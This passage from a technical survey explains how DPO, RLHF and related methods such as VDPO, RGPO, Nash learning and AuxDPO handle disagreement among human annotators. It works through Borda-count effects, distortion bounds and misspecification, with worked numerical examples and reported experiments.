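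Neither version treats the minority as mistaken. A vote of 60 to 40 gives a target of 0.598, which is nearly the same as the actual split. But at a β of 0.1, VDPO amplifies the majority almost as much as DPO does when it has both labels. With only one vote, every target is 2/3, so VDPO is the same as conservative DPO with an ε of 1/3.

Cho, Park and Lee trained two models on Reddit comments, using the comments' scores as votes, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their outputs with the SFT model's. For LLaMA 7B, VDPO won 51.8% of comparisons on held-out prompts from the same data, IPO won 48.8% and DPO 42.1%. With their better settings, conservative DPO won 48.4% and robust DPO 39.6%. For the smaller Pythia 2.8B, VDPO led DPO by only half a point, well within the margin of error. During LLaMA's training, the reward gap kept growing under DPO but levelled off under VDPO, which fits the mathematics.

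Reddit votes are only indirect evidence of which of two answers readers preferred. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one, and a reader can upvote both comments, so scores of 15 and 14 could come from readers who liked both answers equally. A second experiment replaced the votes with scores from GPT-4 and converted each score to a power of two, so that a one-point difference counted as roughly a two-to-one vote. In both experiments, the win rates are based on GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of how good the answers were, so they don't measure whether the model's output reflects the range of opinion.

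### Correcting labels and rating annotators

Two methods from 2026 make stronger judgments about which labels to believe. One, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), uses the language model's own implicit rewards as evidence. After a warm-up on ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's reward gap with the recent average and divides the pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is clean, the label is flipped, or the pair is a tie. Training reinforces a clean label, reverses a flipped one, and shrinks the gap towards zero for a tie. A label that contradicts what the model has learned so far counts as evidence of a flip, so PLC-DPO is likely to reverse a minority label on a question where the model has already learned the majority's view.

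This works well when the labels really are wrong. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method, robust DPO. On one benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO on data with 30% of the labels deliberately flipped still won 61.9% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on the unflipped data.

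Most of PLC-DPO's gain comes from reversing labels. In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the flip option reduced the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option reduced it only to 57.6%. With 5% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO assigned 26.5% of its weight to the flip option. Some of the excess may reflect errors already in the data, but it is impossible to tell an error from an unpopular view by the weights alone. PLC-DPO barely responded to disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset with several labels for each pair, where the average tie weight was 0.090 for disputed pairs and 0.081 for unanimous ones.

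Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), assumes that each pair has one hidden true preference. The method alternates between estimating that preference from the labels and estimating how often each annotator reports it correctly, until the two estimates stabilise. It then keeps the most probable label, drops pairs it classifies as ties, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

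Huang and colleagues write that the hidden preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but their method still treats departures from it as mistakes. Someone who consistently wants shorter answers than the other annotators would receive a low reliability score, and the method would discount that person's labels on other pairs as well. The share of pairs judged to be ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so many disputed pairs never reach training. For those that do, a lower weight slows the growth of the gap but does not limit it. If five equally reliable annotators split 3–2, the pair has a weight of 0.51, against 0.88 for a unanimous pair, but its loss still has no minimum at any finite gap.

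On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, Llama's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all labels at the same position in the list as if they came from one person. The reliability scores for that dataset may therefore not describe any individual.

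### Ties and abstention

Some annotators have no preference, and the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two older models that include a tie as a third outcome. In one, by Rao and Kupper, the chance that A wins is σ(βh − α), where α sets how clear a difference must be before a judge will choose. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. Training on a pair labelled as a tie then pulls h towards zero, but the loss on a pair labelled once, for A, still has no minimum at any finite h.

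In experiments on translation and summarisation, adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse, while the new versions could use them without that loss. The near-ties were pairs with similar automatic quality scores or small implicit-reward gaps, and did not come from annotators who disagreed. Disagreement needs different treatment from indifference. A reward gap of zero does no harm if everyone is indifferent between A and B, but if 60% want A and 40% want B, it keeps the reference model's odds between the two. If the reference model produced B nine times as often as A, the trained model would too, and the majority would get its preferred answer a tenth of the time.

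*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) uses annotator agreement to decide which pairs to train on and when the model should decline to answer. The task was sexism detection, and six annotators had labelled each post. The majority's label became the preferred answer and the opposite label the rejected one, so the pairs treat every minority label as wrong. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.826 when GPT-4o was trained on extra copies of the high-agreement pairs and 0.821 with ordinary DPO. The difference was not statistically significant. Training on random halves of the data worked about as well as training on halves chosen for reliability.

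Agreement was more useful after training. When the model answered only the half of the posts with the highest reliability scores, its accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 87.9% when it chose posts by its confidence alone. The higher figure required the annotators' actual agreement on each test post, which isn't available for new posts. With agreement predicted from the text, accuracy was 88.7%. Abstaining at least sends disputed posts to people instead of settling them by the majority's label, though the accuracy figures still count the majority as right.

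### Learning the split from similar questions

The calculations for a single label treat each pair as if it had its own parameters, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 differently worded questions about closing streets to cars, each labelled by one randomly chosen resident. About 600 labels will favour closing and 400 will oppose it. If the model represents all the questions in much the same way, it cannot fit every label separately, and its loss is lowest at an implied preference of about 60%. One label per pair is then enough to recover the split, but the model stops reflecting it if it trains long enough to memorise the individual questions.

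There is some evidence that real networks can partly recover the split among annotators from single labels on similar pairs. In Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, half the pairs were near-ties, each with one response labelled the winner. DPO kept the model closer to the reference with these pairs than without them, as would be expected if the labels on similar pairs largely cancelled out. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict annotators' agreement from the text of a post. Its predictions correlated with the actual agreement at 0.35, accounting for about 12% of the variation. The wording of a question therefore carries some information about how contested it is, but a model that relied on wording alone would miss most of the differences. Even a model that recovered the split perfectly would amplify the majority preference at the usual values of β.

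## Three groups who want summaries of different lengths

Even a dataset that recorded every split exactly would not show how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally large annotator types who judge summaries. One type strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and one slightly prefers medium. Their scores are:

| Annotator type | Short | Medium | Long |
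|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly wants short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

A model that maximised average satisfaction would mostly write short and long summaries. DPO favours medium ones.

### From scores to output

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators who want long summaries choose medium over long with probability σ(1 − 4), or 4.7%. Annotators of the other two types do so with probability σ(1 − 0), or 73.1%. Across the population, medium therefore beats long (4.7 + 73.1 + 73.1)/3 = 50.3% of the time. By symmetry, it beats short equally often, and short and long tie.

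A single set of scores fits all three results exactly. Short and long summaries have equal scores, and medium summaries score higher by log(0.5032/0.4968), or 0.0127. If the reference model is equally likely to write each length and β is 0.1, DPO's best model is exp(0.0127/0.1), or 1.14, times as likely to write a medium summary as a short one, and the same holds for medium against long. It writes medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%.

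If training used the average scores instead, short and long summaries would each score 1/3 higher than medium ones. The best model would then write each of them exp(0.333/0.1), or 28, times as often as medium summaries, which would make up less than 2% of its output. Its average satisfaction would be 1.33. DPO's is 1.21, slightly below the reference model's 1.22 before any preference training. RLHF has the same problem, since a reward model trained on these choices would also score medium summaries 0.0127 higher.

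Shirali and colleagues call this effect mediocrity promotion, but medium is the only length that nobody scores at 0, so a developer who wanted to protect the worst-served type would choose it. DPO does not favour it for that reason. If the two strong types scored their favourite length at 4.3 instead of 4, medium would narrowly lose to both extremes, though it would still be the only length without a 0.

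### Why DPO follows the Borda count

If the three lengths are equally common in the dataset, and two summaries of the same length each win half the time, medium has a Borda count, or average win rate, of 50.2%, and the other two lengths each have 49.9%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry reward models rank answers by Borda count when something that affects people's choices is missing from the model's input. They call the missing information hidden context, and the annotator's identity is one example. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. Write v(y) for the implicit reward of answer y. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the DPO loss is lowest when every answer satisfies

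average over y′ of σ(v(y) − v(y′)) = Borda count of y

where y′ is another answer drawn from the dataset. The left-hand side rises with v(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher implicit reward. The result concerns how far training raises or lowers each answer relative to the reference model. If the reference model hardly ever writes medium summaries, they can remain rare after DPO.

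IPO gives the same ranking, because it replaces scores with win rates, and the win rate it maximises is the Borda count. With β at 0.1, it would favour medium-length summaries by 1.03 to 1, so its finite targets weaken the preference but don't reverse it.

### What votes leave out

A person who slightly prefers an answer and a person who strongly prefers it each cast one vote. Strength of preference affects only how consistently they vote. A score gap of 3 already gives the preferred answer a 95% chance of being chosen, so a larger gap can add at most 5 percentage points. If the two strong types scored their favourite length at 40 instead of 4, the average satisfaction from long summaries would rise to 13.3, but DPO would favour long over medium by only 1.7 to 1.

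More reliable annotators can make the problem worse. Suppose the scores stay as they are but people become better or worse at picking the answer they value more. This is their choice sharpness, which multiplies every score gap before it enters σ. The effect on the summaries, with β still at 0.1, is as follows:

| Choice sharpness | Medium's win rate against each extreme | DPO's odds of medium to either extreme |
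|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 1 to 2.6 |
| 1 | 50.3% | 1.14 to 1 |
| 2 | 58.8% | 35 to 1 |
| Perfect | 66.7% | 1,024 to 1 |

If annotators never make mistakes, two of the three groups always choose medium summaries over long ones, and the votes don't show how strongly the third group disagrees. Annotators make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their mistakes give information about how strong their preferences are.

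In another, higher-stakes example from Shirali and colleagues, all annotators score the first of two answers at 0.5. Ninety percent score the second at 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and score it at −10. The second answer wins 56% of comparisons, and at β = 0.1 DPO favours it by 11 to 1. Maximising average satisfaction would favour the first answer by about 400 to 1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a similar failure in a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators who understand the voting rule have an incentive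 to misreport their preferences to influence the model.

### The effect of which answers are sampled

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types. One type scores answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average score, at 5, against 4.5 for A and 4 for C.

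B beats A 50.2% of the time, but A beats C 57.5% of the time and B beats C only 52.0% of the time. The more often C appears in the dataset, the more these comparisons help A. If A and B are equally common, DPO ranks B above A until C makes up about 3.7% of the sampled answers, and ranks A above B beyond that.

This happens because no single set of scores fits all three win rates, so training fits the common comparisons better than the rare ones. Nobody's preferences have changed, and collecting more data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair. In the summary example, one set of scores does fit every win rate, so medium stays ahead whatever the mix of lengths in the dataset.

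Developers can change the mix of answers in a preference dataset without meaning to, because it depends on which models wrote the answers and how the developers sampled them. Adding near-duplicates of one answer has the same effect as sampling that answer more often.

### Evidence from Pew surveys

Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center to see whether such reversals could occur with real opinions. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans and Republican leaners (45%), Democrats and Democratic leaners (48%), and everyone else (7%). They estimated each group's scores by assuming that the share of the group choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of the option's score.

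When all options were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score and was the Republicans' first choice and the smallest group's second. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to change which option had the highest Borda count.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling while keeping every option in the sample could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

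These figures show how often a reversal is possible, not how often one would happen in a real dataset. Borda count and average score agreed on most questions, perhaps because the groups often gave similar answers. The respondents were choosing one option for themselves, not comparing a chatbot's replies. The estimated scores treat disagreement within a party as noise in a shared preference, so a party split between two firmly held views would look the same as one whose members were all indifferent. No language model was trained on the surveys, so they are evidence only about the voting rule.

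### The worst case for DPO and RLHF

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much average satisfaction a method can lose. Each person's satisfaction with an answer is a number between 0 and 1. For each population, the paper divides the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve by the average satisfaction the method's model achieves. The method's distortion is this ratio for the population where it is largest. Both models must stay within the same KL divergence of the reference model, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

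The results depend on choice sharpness, k. A person who values A at a and B at b chooses A with probability σ(k(a − b)). The paper calls k β, but it describes the annotators and is unrelated to the penalty weight, which the developer sets. If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k is 4.6 and 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group's strong preference exactly balances the large group's weak one, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. With one comparison per person, no method can tell which answer is special, yet its average value is 2.34 times that of any other. With enough possible answers, a guess will almost always miss it. For any k, the smallest distortion that a method can guarantee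 in this setting is

k / (4σ(k) − 2)

This grows roughly as k/2 when k is large, which fits the summary example, where sharper choices hid more of what people felt.

In this analysis the language model has no KL limit, so DPO and RLHF with a single reward model both end up always giving the answer with the highest Borda count, and they have the same distortion. The original paper showed that this distortion is at least about k for large k and at most of order k². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper bound to exactly twice the unavoidable minimum, which makes the bound 4.69 when k is 4.6.

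*Distortion of AI Alignment* uses a construction with three answers to prove that a KL limit can make the distortion grow exponentially with k. In a smaller version of that construction, suppose k is 4.6 and 95% of people value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 5% value only B, at 1. C makes up 98% of the answers in the dataset, and A and B make up 1% each.

Nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are then against C. B wins 5.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.8%, so B has the higher Borda count. If the reference model almost never writes C, and the KL limit lets the trained model move freely between A and B but not to C, DPO and RLHF will choose B. A's average value is 0.19, which is 3.8 times B's 0.05, and A would beat B in 68% of direct comparisons.

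The construction needs a dataset very unlike the reference model's own output. The paper leaves open how bad the distortion can be when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* and take a more favourable view. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and call it "a decent utilitarian aligner".

The distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Modern datasets can break this condition. For example, some Olmo 3 pairs match a large model's answer with a small model's. The more reassuring bounds do not cover such data, though this doesn't mean that Olmo 3's distortion is large.

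### Nash learning from human feedback

In the A, B and C example, the fitted scores are misleading because they come mostly from comparisons with an answer that the model will rarely give. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids this by using the probability that people prefer one answer to another, instead of a score for each answer. It trains a model whose answers people tend to prefer to those of other models.

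The method treats training as a game between two language models. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and a model's payoff is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. A KL penalty reduces each model's payoff as it moves away from the reference model. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The rules are the same for both players, so neither has an advantage at equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the aim is a model whose output people prefer to any other model's.

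This works even when preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, then any model that always gives one answer will lose to another model. With no KL penalty, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. The 2023 paper introduced Nash-MD, an algorithm for finding an equilibrium. At each step, the model plays against a blend of itself and the reference model, then shifts probability towards the answers that do well. In the tabular case, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

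Nash learning achieves the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee, k/(4σ(k) − 2), however developers sample the pairs and whatever the KL limit. The proof uses the fact that its model wins at least half the time against every model within the limit, including the one with the highest average satisfaction. Write N for the average satisfaction of the Nash model and M for that of the best model. The curve of σ lies below a straight-line bound in the two values, which gives

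0 ≤ (Nash model's win rate − 1/2) ≤ kN/4 − (σ(k) − 1/2)M

and rearranging gives M/N ≤ k/(4σ(k) − 2). In the example where DPO chose B, Nash learning would choose A, because it compares the answers that the model can actually give.

Nash learning does not fix the summary example. Medium beats both short and long, so with no KL limit the equilibrium is to write medium summaries every time. The average satisfaction is then 1 instead of 1.33. Dividing the scores by 4 puts them between 0 and 1 and gives a k of 4. The guarantee for that k is 2.07, so losing a factor of 1.33 is well within it. Nash learning still uses votes, and the average scores cannot be worked out from votes unless each vote is linked to the person who cast it.

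### Worst cases and measured losses

A distortion bound describes the worst-case population that fits the assumptions, which may be very different from the people who labelled a particular dataset. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on each person's scale, which choices cannot determine because they reveal only the gaps between scores.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees as the true values. They simulated one comparison per person for training and tested the results on held-out people. In the main experiment, the simulated choices always followed the ratings, so k was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. They also calculated distortion for each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, and recorded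 the worst group's figure.

For Nash learning, it averaged 1.28, meaning that the worst-served group could have been 28% more satisfied with the best single mix of coffees for its members. That loss is real but far from unlimited. With k at 4, the figure was 1.27, compared with a theoretical limit of 2.07 for the whole population. The experiment gives no typical figure for DPO because it did not include DPO or RLHF, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the texts a language model can write.

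A good average can hide losses for particular groups. Nash learning raised average satisfaction compared with serving the four coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. Random serving had a worst-group distortion of only 1.12. Brodkey and colleagues' method, which can serve different mixes to different groups, reduced it to 1.08. This approach could help even more in the summary example. The best single model achieves an average satisfaction of 1.33, but if a model had access to each reader's type and wrote the length that reader wanted, the average would be (4 + 4 + 1)/3, or 3.

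## Three answers compared unequally often

The summary calculations let the model give each length any probability, so DPO and RLHF reached the same compromise. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so a change that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that DPO can then make the best answer less likely and leave the model worse than before training. Depending on how often annotators compared each pair of answers, this can happen even with unlimited data and annotators who all share one set of scores.

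### The nearest scores the model can express

Every setting of a model's parameters implies a set of implicit rewards. If the true scores are among these sets, DPO finds them. If they are not, the model is misspecified, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the implicit rewards that minimise

sum over pairs of n · KL(true preference ‖ implied preference)

where n is the number of times annotators compared the pair. They describe this as a projection, like finding the point on a line that is nearest to a point off it. Pairs with more comparisons count for more in the distance, so changing the counts can change which point is nearest. Only the proportions matter. Ten times as many labels on every pair would give the same answer.

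### A model with one parameter

In their example, answers A, B and C have true scores of 1, 2 and 0. People therefore choose B over A 73% of the time, A over C 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The model has a single adjustable parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average score is 1.

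Raising θ makes A more common and B rarer, and lowering it does the opposite. C is always between them, so the model cannot represent the true order of B, A, C. At best, it can put B first with a negative θ.

The gaps in implicit reward are 2βθ for A over B, βθ for A over C and −βθ for B over C. DPO settles where

2n(AB) · [σ(2βθ) − 0.27] + n(AC) · [σ(βθ) − 0.73] + n(BC) · [0.88 − σ(−βθ)] = 0

Comparisons of A with C push θ up, because people prefer A. The other two pairs push it down. Gopalan and colleagues tried 5 comparisons of A with B, 5 of B with C and 50 of A with C, then 10 of each. Their results, which correspond to a β of 1, were:

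| Method | Comparisons (AB, BC, AC) | θ | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| IPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.97 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| IPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.03 |
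| AuxDPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

With the uneven counts, DPO gives the best answer the lowest probability of the three. If the other two pairs have 5 comparisons each, this starts once A and C have been compared 19 times. IPO starts to fail at exactly the same count, because its finite targets shorten the step without changing its direction. A model that could set all three probabilities freely would fit every pair exactly, whatever the counts.

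The general proof applies when β is large enough to keep the model near its starting point. But in this example the gaps are exactly proportional to θ, so a smaller β just multiplies the error. At a β of 0.1, the uneven counts result in a θ of 4, and the model gives the best answer 0.03% of the time.

### When a separate reward model helps

RLHF can avoid the reversal because it learns the scores before it has to deal with the language model's limits. A reward model with a free score for each answer recovers the gaps between 1, 2 and 0 from either set of counts, provided each pair has enough labels. Near θ = 0, the language model's average score is about 1 − θ/3 and its KL divergence from the reference is about θ²/3. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises roughly

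1 − θ/3 − βθ²/3

which is highest at θ = −1/(2β). The comparison counts do not appear. With β at 1 the formula gives −0.5, though this is only an approximation. The exact optimum is close to −1, where the model gives B about two-thirds of the time and the average score is 1.42.

RLHF loses this advantage if the reward model has the same limits as the language model. Suppose the reward model can only give A, B and C scores of s, −s and 0. With the uneven counts, it learns an s of 0.40, and reinforcement learning then moves θ to 0.40, the same value DPO reached.

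Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out the general pattern in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They measure performance as the true average score minus the KL penalty, and assume unlimited data and perfect training.

| Reward model can express the true scores | Language model can express the best output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | DPO and RLHF do equally well |
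| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

When only the language model is limited, even a version of DPO that collects labels on fresh answers during training cannot always close the gap.

Shi and colleagues argue that language models are more likely than reward models of the same size to be too limited. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas a language model trained by DPO has to choose each token with the right probability, which depends on all the ways the reference model might continue from there. This is harder even if the scores are simple. But developers sometimes use a much smaller reward model. In 2022, OpenAI paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model, and that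 pairing could fall on the side of the table that favours DPO.

Limited data can also favour RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the first token's contribution to the score. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted to use only a few features has an error of order k log d / n, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d/n. DPO's target is not sparse because it combines the scores with the reference model's predictions.

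Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and used an existing harmlessness model's scores as the true scores. When they froze half of the language model's layers and gave RLHF the true scores, RLHF did better than DPO. When they weakened the reward model and trained the whole language model, DPO did better. DPO sampled fresh answers in these runs. The results support the table's predictions, but the models were small and nobody labelled anything for the experiments. Shi and colleagues also suggest that the reward model was weak in one of the 2023 experiments in which DPO beat PPO.

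### How AuxDPO works

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, tries to reach the RLHF result without training a reward model. It adds a learned offset, δ, to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. The offsets account for the part of the scores that the language model cannot express. To stop them from also absorbing the part it can express, AuxDPO requires that

average over the reference model's answers of δ(y) · ∇log ρ(y) = 0

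where ∇log ρ(y) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes answer y more likely. Offsets that meet this condition would not change the first step of reinforcement learning if someone added them to the rewards.

In the three-answer example, that direction is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so A and B must have equal offsets. These cancel when annotators compare A with B, so that pair alone determines θ. With β at 1, the gap 2θ must equal 1 − 2, so θ is −0.5. The other two pairs then fit perfectly if the offsets for A and B are 1.5 higher than C's. The result is the same however often annotators compared each pair, as long as they compared every pair at least once.

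AuxDPO restores the best answer to first place, but not the whole order. No method could restore the whole order, because no value of θ produces it. Gopalan and colleagues write that AuxDPO keeps the correct order, but their figures show C at 30% and A at 19%. AuxDPO also doesn't reach the exact RLHF optimum in this case, because it relies on the same large-β approximation.

### Tests on language models

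Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions they turned into pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and RewardBench 2, which supplies a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt. They trained the models either on part of the benchmark used for testing or on UltraFeedback, a large dataset with AI-generated labels, and measured how often a model gave the chosen answer the higher probability.

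AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. The differences were often largest when the training data came from a different source than the test data. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B improved on its original RewardBench 2 accuracy by 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO. Qwen3 improved by 18% with AuxDPO but got 8% worse with DPO. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro after the same training, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%.

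They also varied how much of each model they trained. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the explanation that limited models cause the problem. The evidence that comparison counts matter is weaker, because they varied the counts only in the three-answer example. They also left RLHF out of the language-model tests, so those tests do not show that RLHF would have avoided DPO's losses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

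### Where disagreement comes in

All the annotators in the three-answer example have the same preferences, given by the scores 1, 2 and 0. They mark different answers only because their choices are partly random. The failure comes from the model's limits and the uneven comparison counts.

Disagreement can add a different problem, which a larger model does not solve. If one set of scores explains people's choices, the log-odds that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A add up to zero for any three answers. In the first example with two annotator types, the log-odds are 0.98, 0.98 and −3, which add up to about −1. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the error caused by a model's own limits from the error caused by nonzero sums like this one, and proves that a bigger model can remove only the first.

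RLHF's separate reward model does not help with that second error, because it also has to assign a single score to each answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the cycle from the Nash learning example, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If annotators compared every pair equally often, an unrestricted reward model would score all three answers the same. If they compared C with A ten times as often as each of the other pairs, it would rank C first and A last, as would an unrestricted DPO model. AuxDPO's offsets cannot fix this either, because there are no true scores for them to recover.

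Real data may compare some answers more often than others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a model's sampled answers tend to cluster around a few ideas. Some topics can also appear more often than others. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that PRISM, a dataset of judgments from more than 1,500 people, includes unguided conversations as well as ones about values and controversial subjects. When the same parameters handle several topics, this mix affects how much weight DPO gives to the disputed ones.

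Extra comparisons of a disputed pair can change how often the policy produces each answer without reversing their order. Suppose annotators in the three-answer example split evenly between A and C because they want different things, while the other two preferences stay the same. With β at 1 and the same number of comparisons for each pair, the DPO policy produces B 54% of the time. With 50 comparisons of A and C and 5 of each other pair, it produces B 41% of the time. The extra, evenly split comparisons pull θ towards zero, which limits a change that most people want on the other two pairs.

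Some synthetic data avoids the problem of incompatible preferences. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), developers can ensure that a single set of scores fits the pairs by using one generator for the good answers and another for the bad ones. The Olmo 3 pairs written by a large and a small Qwen model have this form. A limited language model could still fail to express those scores.

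*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues about reward models that can only add up weighted features of an answer. When voters disagree about other answers, fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss can make it rank an answer above one that every voter prefers to it. RLHF can therefore also produce a reversal, through its reward model.

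Dong and colleagues come closest to an experimental test. They split a reward model's error into the part caused by treating different answers as identical and the part caused by preferences that no scores can fit, and they extend the analysis to DPO. On ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest when the model could make an intermediate number of distinctions. An ideal model could ignore distinctions it did not need, so this pattern probably reflects the limits of training. They drew the two answers in each pair independently and did not vary how often each particular pair was compared. No published experiment appears to have varied this while training a language model by DPO on pairs that people really disagree about.

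## Three simulated types of annotator

Researchers who simulate annotators know each one's exact preferences, so they can check a trained model against the true average score. Shirali and colleagues did this with three annotator types that disagree about length, much like those in the summary example.

They took 160,800 training pairs and 17,104 test pairs from HH-RLHF and replaced the original labels with generated ones. Each simulated type scores an answer by the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer. One type prefers a high total, one a low total, and one a total in between. The types are equally common and choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.

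In one version of the training data, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair, and the data did not record which type. In the other, all three types labelled each pair repeatedly until they agreed, and only the agreed label went into the data. Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on each version twice, once as an explicit reward model and once by DPO. The table shows how often the trained scores ranked the two answers in a test pair in the same order as the true average of the three types' scores. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

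| Training labels | Explicit reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| One label that all three types agreed on | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Information about the annotators raised both methods' scores by 4.3 points, but the reward model scored 22 points higher than DPO with either set of labels. The worst reward model scored 85.4% after training on anonymous labels, while the best DPO model scored 75.2% with labels from every annotator type. DPO's gain from this information ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 points across runs.

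Disagreement alone cannot explain the 22-point gap, since both methods would reach the same ranking with unlimited data and unrestricted models. One possible cause is that Shirali and colleagues gave DPO a uniform reference model, which makes the implicit reward β times the log-probability of the answer, plus a constant. Language models generally give longer texts lower probabilities, so DPO probably began with a strong preference for short answers that the reward model did not have. The language model may also have been less able than the reward model to express the scores. The experiment did not separate these causes, and the gap might be smaller with an ordinary reference model.

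The test also measured only how the models rank existing answers. Nobody sampled new answers from the DPO models or used the reward models for reinforcement learning. A model that ranks most test pairs correctly can still write answers of the wrong length.

### What anonymous labels leave out

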